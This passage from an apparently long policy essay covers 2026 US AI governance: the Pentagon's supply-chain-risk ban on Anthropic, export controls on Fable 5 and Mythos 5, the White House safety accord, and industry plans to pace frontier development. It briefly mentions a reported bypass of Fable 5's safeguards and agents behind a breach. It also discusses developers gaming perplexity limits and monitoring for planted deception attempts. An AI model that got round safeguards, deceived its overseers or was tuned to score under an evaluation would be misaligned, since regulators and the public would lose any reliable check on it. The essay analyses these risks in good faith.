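| Result | August 27: designation and wider bans unlawful | September 25: Pentagon ban upheld, 2–1 |

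The difference in wording explains much of the conflict. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the second law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defense system built on Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

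The courts disagreed more directly about the Pentagon's motive. The D.C. Circuit noted that the Pentagon had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy for AI safety and kept doing business with the company. Judge Rita Lin in California relied on Michael's memo, in which he partly attributed the increased risk to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Her reading seems more convincing, because a press statement cannot make software malfunction. She also found that government lawyers had changed their explanation, first warning that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation, then arguing that it might deliver a sabotaged update. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

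The Washington ruling could make safeguards a disadvantage in selling to the government. A developer that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests has deliberately changed what the model does, and having good reasons no longer protects it from exclusion. The Pentagon would still have to find a national security need to exclude it. But National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that even ordinary features, such as a software company's ability to cut off customers who don't pay, could now count as a supply-chain risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had meant the law for hostile or deceptive conduct.

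The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defense work, while other federal agencies can still use it. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

### Whether the company's structure made refusal possible

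The academics Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg argue in *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that company structure helps explain why Anthropic and OpenAI responded differently. OpenAI can defend a controversial contract as income that will eventually fund its nonprofit parent's charitable work, but Anthropic has no charitable parent, so it has to defend the same contract as a step toward safe AI.

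This is plausible, but two companies are a small sample, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic's trust took part in the decision. The company's structure probably helped by letting directors accept a loss for its mission and by limiting investors' power to replace them. But the structure did not determine which commitments the company would keep, since Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause training in the same month that it refused the Pentagon. The convictions of Amodei and his colleagues seem to explain the refusal better.

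The $200 million contract was a small loss for Anthropic, which earned that much about every 26 hours in the third quarter of 2026. But Anthropic told the California court that the wider bans could eliminate 50–100% of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and over 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns.

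The March injunction prevented much of this damage. By September, the D.C. Circuit could cite reports that Anthropic's valuation had risen above $900 billion since the ban. The refusal may have attracted some customers and employees, but better models and rapid sales growth could explain the increase on their own. A smaller company might not have survived long enough to win in court.

### Testing and the June executive order

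The federal government's main body for testing AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Developers voluntarily let it evaluate models before release, but it cannot block a release. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed making these evaluations mandatory. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that CAISI still could not block a release under this plan, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse deployments that failed its tests.

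On June 2, Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

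The order did not require developers to do anything. One clause specifies that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. Officials could still use their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department did so ten days later.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, it received a letter from the Commerce Department about Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter did not order a worldwide shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not separate foreign users from Americans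 at such short notice.

The administration said Amazon and five other companies had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that gave access to the stronger model's full hacking abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It also said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so either officials had learned something new or different parts of the government disagreed.

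The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. One of the rules cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet the licence requirement covered foreigners everywhere. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the requirement.

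On June 26, the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that work with Anthropic had produced "significant progress" on the risks, Fortune (2026) reported. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30 but reserved the right to impose them again, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

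Two White House offices asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. OpenAI agreed but objected to making the arrangement permanent. The Next Web (2026) reported that officials approved access customer by customer.

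| Federal action | What it required of developers | Binding on them? | Effect on a named model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing | Nothing; developers can volunteer models | No | No known delay |
| Executive order, June 2 | Nothing; developers can offer early access | No | None directly |
| Commerce Department letter, June 12 | A licence for any foreign person's use of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Yes | Anthropic disabled both; controls ended June 30 |
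| White House request, June | A limited release of GPT-5.6 | No | Limited launch June 26; general release in July |

The law did not require OpenAI to agree, but the company was probably under pressure to do so because the government had forced a rival's models offline two weeks earlier.

### Attempts to override state laws

Lathrop GPM, a law firm, says the June order builds on Trump's December 2025 order against state regulation of AI. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Congress would have to pass any general override.

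OpenAI's June proposal would write the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and override state rules on the same risks. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft bill for a national framework at about the same time. A single national law would spare developers several versions of the same duty. But Khan warns that Congress could cancel the state laws years before CAISI had the methods and staff to replace them.

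Congress had passed no general override by early December 2026, so the state laws stood. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January 2027. They can then block an override they oppose, but they would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses, to pass a federal law of their own.

### A general rule and an order to one company

The Commerce Department's letter took a named frontier model off the market within hours. No state or European AI safety law is known to have done that. The letter came three days after Fable 5's release. If the danger had been as serious as officials feared, waiting for legislation would have been reckless.

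But a developer loses more from an order to it alone than from a rule that also holds back its rivals. In the release model, the company would lose the full 100 under such an order but only 30 under the rule, because it would not fall behind. While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic's competitors could keep selling their models, including some that Anthropic said could find the same flaws.

The fairness of such an order is also harder to check. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left" company less than four months earlier, so people could reasonably suspect a political motive. The White House's request to OpenAI two weeks later is evidence against that suspicion, as is the report from Amazon, an Anthropic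 investor.

A law could let officials act just as quickly while requiring them to give reasons, apply the same test to rival models and defend the decision before a judge. Anthropic has said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under such a process. Without one, developers have a reason to stay on good terms with whoever holds office. In a brief supporting Anthropic in the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the Pentagon's measures could discourage the people who understand the technology best from openly debating its dangers.

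## Agreements among rival developers to slow down or accept checks

If developers agreed to hold back together, none would fall behind the others, as Anthropic risked doing when Fable 5 was offline in June 2026. That September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI backed a slower pace, and six companies signed an accord on audits at the White House. But no two developers are publicly known to have agreed to delay a model.

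### How companies kept their earlier promises

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to let outsiders test their models before release and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nine more companies joined later.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about each promise. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would also have scored zero, so the results measure openness better than they measure safety. Still, rivals have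 little reason to rely on a promise that outsiders cannot check.

The 2023 commitments did not require any company to hold back a model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also required them to assign staff and resources to this work. However, each company chose its own thresholds, and none faced a penalty for breaking its commitments.

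Companies that signed the Seoul commitments were supposed to publish their safety policies by February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then, written for future models, and did not finish its policy until August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, weeks before it published a report on the model's safety tests, and 60 British legislators later accused it of breaking its Seoul promises. In February 2026, the commitments also did not stop Anthropic from dropping its general promise to pause even if its rivals kept going.

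### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The executives represented Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

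The one-page accord has four points, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. On December 3, the White House and the companies agreed on dates for carrying them out, CNA reported:

| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls on dangerous capabilities and unintended access to computer systems | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; meet minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
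| An internal team to check that the controls work | December 31, 2026 |
| An external auditor or evaluator | December 31, 2026 |
| An independent board committee to oversee the work | "Aim" to meet by January 31, 2027 |

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories accepted that writing the measures into law might later make sense.

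The external auditor assesses whether a company's controls operate "as intended". A company whose controls are designed to do little can therefore pass, and could still release a dangerous model that the controls were never meant to catch. The accord shares this weakness with state laws under which companies are audited against their own frameworks. The four points also do not specify when a company should delay a model.

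The board committees will differ a lot in strength. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can already halt a release, and Anthropic has a safety and risk committee with two directors. At Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, one shareholder at each company holds most of the votes and can replace directors who displease him, even if they are formally independent.

Duball reports that Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only strong liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the risks. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves some questions unanswered. The December deadlines make the accord more useful than the earlier promises, because in January anyone can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is. California might be able to fine a large developer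 under SB 53 for giving a materially false answer about how it manages catastrophic risk.

Companies have continued to sign broader promises. In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia endorsed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles III, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

### From a letter to a plan

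The push to slow down together began among employees. In July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,100 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. It did not ask for a pause. It said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet had the means to slow the whole frontier.

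The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Signatories wanted different things. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

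Amodei published a plan on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for it. AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and the Hugging Face breach showed what a large group of badly behaved agents could do. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training, safeguards and incidents.
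2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including on how to verify compliance.

Amodei argued that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. He argued that an extra year or two now would allow much more useful work on alignment. His argument would be stronger if each company committed a specific share of its staff and computing power to safety during a slowdown.

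Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. It planned to give evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reports that Sam Altman promised the same access at OpenAI and that Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also outlined a possible federal law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit both the general pace of frontier development and the use of AI to improve itself.

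OpenAI made its own proposal the same month. On November 22, Pachocki called for common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expanded on the idea on November 30. They wanted limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with developers showing adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could rise as safeguards improved. The first should depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor a model's behavior, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

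### Can perplexity measure a limit?

OpenAI suggested setting the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gives the tokens that actually follow the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Suppose a model gives the next four correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. These multiply to 1/256, so its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model has a lower perplexity.

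The measure is useful for an agreement because a developer can calculate it during training, so a limit could apply before a model is finished and before release rules apply. It also changes gradually as models improve, whereas a test of hacking skill may show no progress until a model suddenly passes.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. His criticism carries weight because he led the 2020 research that showed how predictably a model's text prediction improves with more data and computing.

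A developer near the limit would want its model to score worse, which is usually easier than making it score better. For example, if the limit prohibits a perplexity below 4, a model that reaches 3.9 after its first stage of training would break it. The developer could then train the model to act as an agent, making it much better at long tasks but slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. If its perplexity rose to 4.2 as a result, the model would comply with the limit despite being more dangerous than before.

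An agreement could close this gap by requiring a perplexity measurement after the first stage of training, on secret text that an outside evaluator chooses. It would also have to adjust for differences in how companies divide text into tokens. These fixes would not account for what a model learns later in training, so they would not address Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning. OpenAI wants to use perplexity "alongside other evaluations", so his objections are strongest against relying on perplexity alone.

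The measurement that lets developers move past a limit may be the harder one. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* points out that Pachocki did not specify what the first limit should be or when it might take effect. "Reliably monitor" could mean detecting 90% of planted attempts to deceive the developer, or 99.9%, and rivals would have to agree on a figure before they knew which of them would reach it first.

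### Who has acted alone

| Developer | What it has done or promised alone | What it wants from the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators; published its perplexity figures | Limits on the pace of progress and on AI-led AI development |
| OpenAI | Paused its most advanced training in September; promised evaluators the access of an employee; published its perplexity figures | Common capability limits, with proof of safeguards before passing them |
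| Google | No separate slowdown known | An international standards body, proposed by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis |
| Meta | No separate slowdown known | Further industry standards, with the accord as a start |
| xAI | No separate slowdown known | A slower pace, which Musk has endorsed |

The companies have mostly acted alone where they lose little business by doing so. Evaluators take up staff time and might expose an embarrassing failure, but a company can still launch its next model on schedule. OpenAI's 11-day pause hurt its business more, and Altman and Brockman cited that harm as a reason for common standards. Anthropic and OpenAI both want longer restraint to apply to all developers.

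This could be an excuse for waiting, but judging by the race models described earlier, it also seems reasonable. Sharing perplexity figures is a useful first step because companies give up less than they would by pausing, and each can see roughly how far ahead the others are.

### What would stop a company from cheating

In the invented example from the first section, a company whose rivals all wait still gains 30 by releasing early and expects to lose only 20. An agreement to wait would therefore fail unless breaking it carried an expected penalty of more than 10. If evaluators detected half of violations, the penalty for a detected violation would have to exceed 20.

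Now suppose some rivals have not signed, and losing ground to them accounts for half of the loss of 70 from falling behind in the example. The gain from breaking the agreement rises to 65, and the expected penalty would have to exceed 45. Leaving out important competitors makes a weak penalty much less likely to work.

Embedded evaluators would do most to detect cheating, since a company can train a model for months before anyone outside knows it exists. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are public officials with legal powers, while a group such as METR needs the company's permission to be there. An evaluator that depends on the company for access or payment has a reason not to antagonize it. A law, or a contract that the company could not end on its own, would protect the evaluator better.

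The only penalty for breaking the accord is bad publicity. Rivals could deter violations by threatening to end their own restraint if a company breaks the agreement. That works only if they would find out quickly, and carrying out the threat would also harm the public, because all the companies would start racing again. The companies could instead deposit money that a violator would lose, but each has tens of billions of dollars at stake, so even a $1 billion deposit might not be enough.

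The accord's six signatories do not include Microsoft, Amazon, France's Mistral or any Chinese developer. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another difficulty. A developer that agrees not to publish a more capable one still cannot take back those already downloaded, and people outside the agreement can keep training them.

### When cooperation becomes a cartel

US competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint slowdown could look like an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, which the Sherman Act may forbid. Customers who proved harm could recover three times their losses. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection, but an agreement to do less research does not obviously qualify.

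Some forms of cooperation carry less legal risk. In 2014, US authorities advised that companies could generally share technical details of cyberattacks and defenses. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this advice does not settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. A joint promise to admit evaluators should also be fairly safe, since each company would still decide for itself what to build and when to sell it. Legal risk is therefore highest for agreements on pace, which would do the most to reduce what a company loses by falling behind.

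Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and didn't need a waiver to do so, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The two positions are compatible, because talking about safety carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing on how fast to develop AI.

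Officials have shown little interest in an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concern. The department can review a proposed agreement in advance and say whether it would sue. That would give companies some reassurance, but customers could still sue.

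Developers could avoid most of the antitrust problem by asking Congress to set the limit. American law generally lets competitors lobby together, and a company that slows down because a statute requires it is not colluding with its rivals. However, Trump opposes federal AI legislation, so this route would probably take longer than a private agreement.

### An industry body under a public supervisor

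A private agreement could also work under government supervision, as part of US securities regulation does. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a nonprofit funded by brokerage firms, writes rules for them, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Most firms that sell securities to the public must belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments.

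| | The White House accord | Industry body under a public supervisor | Direct regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The companies | The industry body, with public approval | A government agency |
| Who checks | Auditors the companies hire | The body's inspectors, whose work the agency reviews | The agency's inspectors |
| Penalty | Bad publicity | Fines or expulsion | Fines or an order to stop |
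| Main weakness | A company can ignore it | Members may write rules that suit themselves | The agency may lack expertise or act slowly |

An AI body of this kind could probably afford more specialists in frontier models than the European AI Office has. It could also update a technical test in weeks, while a legislature might need years. Government supervision also helps with competition law, because the Supreme Court has shielded securities firms from antitrust suits over some joint conduct that the SEC closely oversees.

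American stockbrokers are also a warning about agreements among rivals. Members of the New York Stock Exchange charged fixed commissions for more than 180 years, including four decades under SEC supervision, until the SEC ended the practice in 1975. The exchange's rules protected investors in many ways, but the fixed commissions let members avoid competing on price.

Self-regulation would be harder for frontier AI developers than for US brokerages, which regulate themselves through FINRA. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single brokerage can easily dominate it. With only five to ten frontier developers, every inspection would involve a direct rival, and the body could lose much of its funding if one member left. A developer could also leave a voluntary body and carry on as before, whereas a brokerage that leaves FINRA cannot keep selling to the public.

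A supervised industry body therefore seems best suited to technical work such as choosing tests, training evaluators and investigating incidents. A government agency should set the capability limits, because the industry body's members would be tempted to put each limit just beyond what any of them could reach soon, so they could all comply without changing their plans.

### Would the leaders shut out their rivals?

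Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Cohere would benefit from weaker barriers to entry, but the merits of the objection do not depend on Cohere's motives.

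An agreement can exclude smaller companies by imposing fixed costs. If auditors and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it on them, while one with $200 million would spend 10%. An agreement can avoid much of this by covering only highly capable models, much as SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for large developers.

The effect on competition also depends on the type of limit. If every company slows to the same rate, the leader stays ahead. A fixed ceiling on capability lets smaller rivals catch up while the leader waits. OpenAI's proposal is closer to a ceiling, while Amodei's plan includes limits on the rate of progress, so Ferguson's warning about moats applies more to Amodei's. But a ceiling could also favor the leaders if smaller rivals lacked the staff and computing power to prove that their safeguards were good enough to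 move past it.

Smaller companies, customers and independent researchers should therefore have a say in the rules. The agreement should also have an end date, because otherwise a safety measure meant to be temporary could permanently favor whoever was ahead when it began. A public supervisor could renew the agreement if the danger remained.

### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

Amodei wants to avoid a slowdown that lets China overtake the United States. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports tighter controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorized distillation (training one model on another's output).

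American developers could lose their lead by slowing down if Chinese developers don't slow down too. Suppose, as an invented example, that American developers are eight months ahead and work at half speed for two years. They make 12 months' worth of progress in that time, which gives them the extra year that Amodei wants. If Chinese developers continue at full speed, they make 24 months' worth and end up four months ahead.

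But if half of Chinese progress comes from copying American advances, and that half slows down too, the Chinese developers make only 18 months' worth of progress and the Americans keep a two-month lead. Chip controls could widen that lead, but they could also encourage China to build its own chips, which would make later controls less effective.

Americans might also accept a smaller lead if the main danger is losing control of AI, because a company that loses control of its most capable model does not benefit from having built it first. This argument is weaker for military uses, where a government may fear a rival's models because they work as intended.

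An agreement that includes China would be more effective but harder to verify. The Chinese government would have to let outsiders inspect training runs, or both sides would have to rely on signs such as chip purchases and electricity use. Amodei welcomed a much smaller first step, the White House's efforts in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help contain an escaped model, but it would not oblige either country to slow down.
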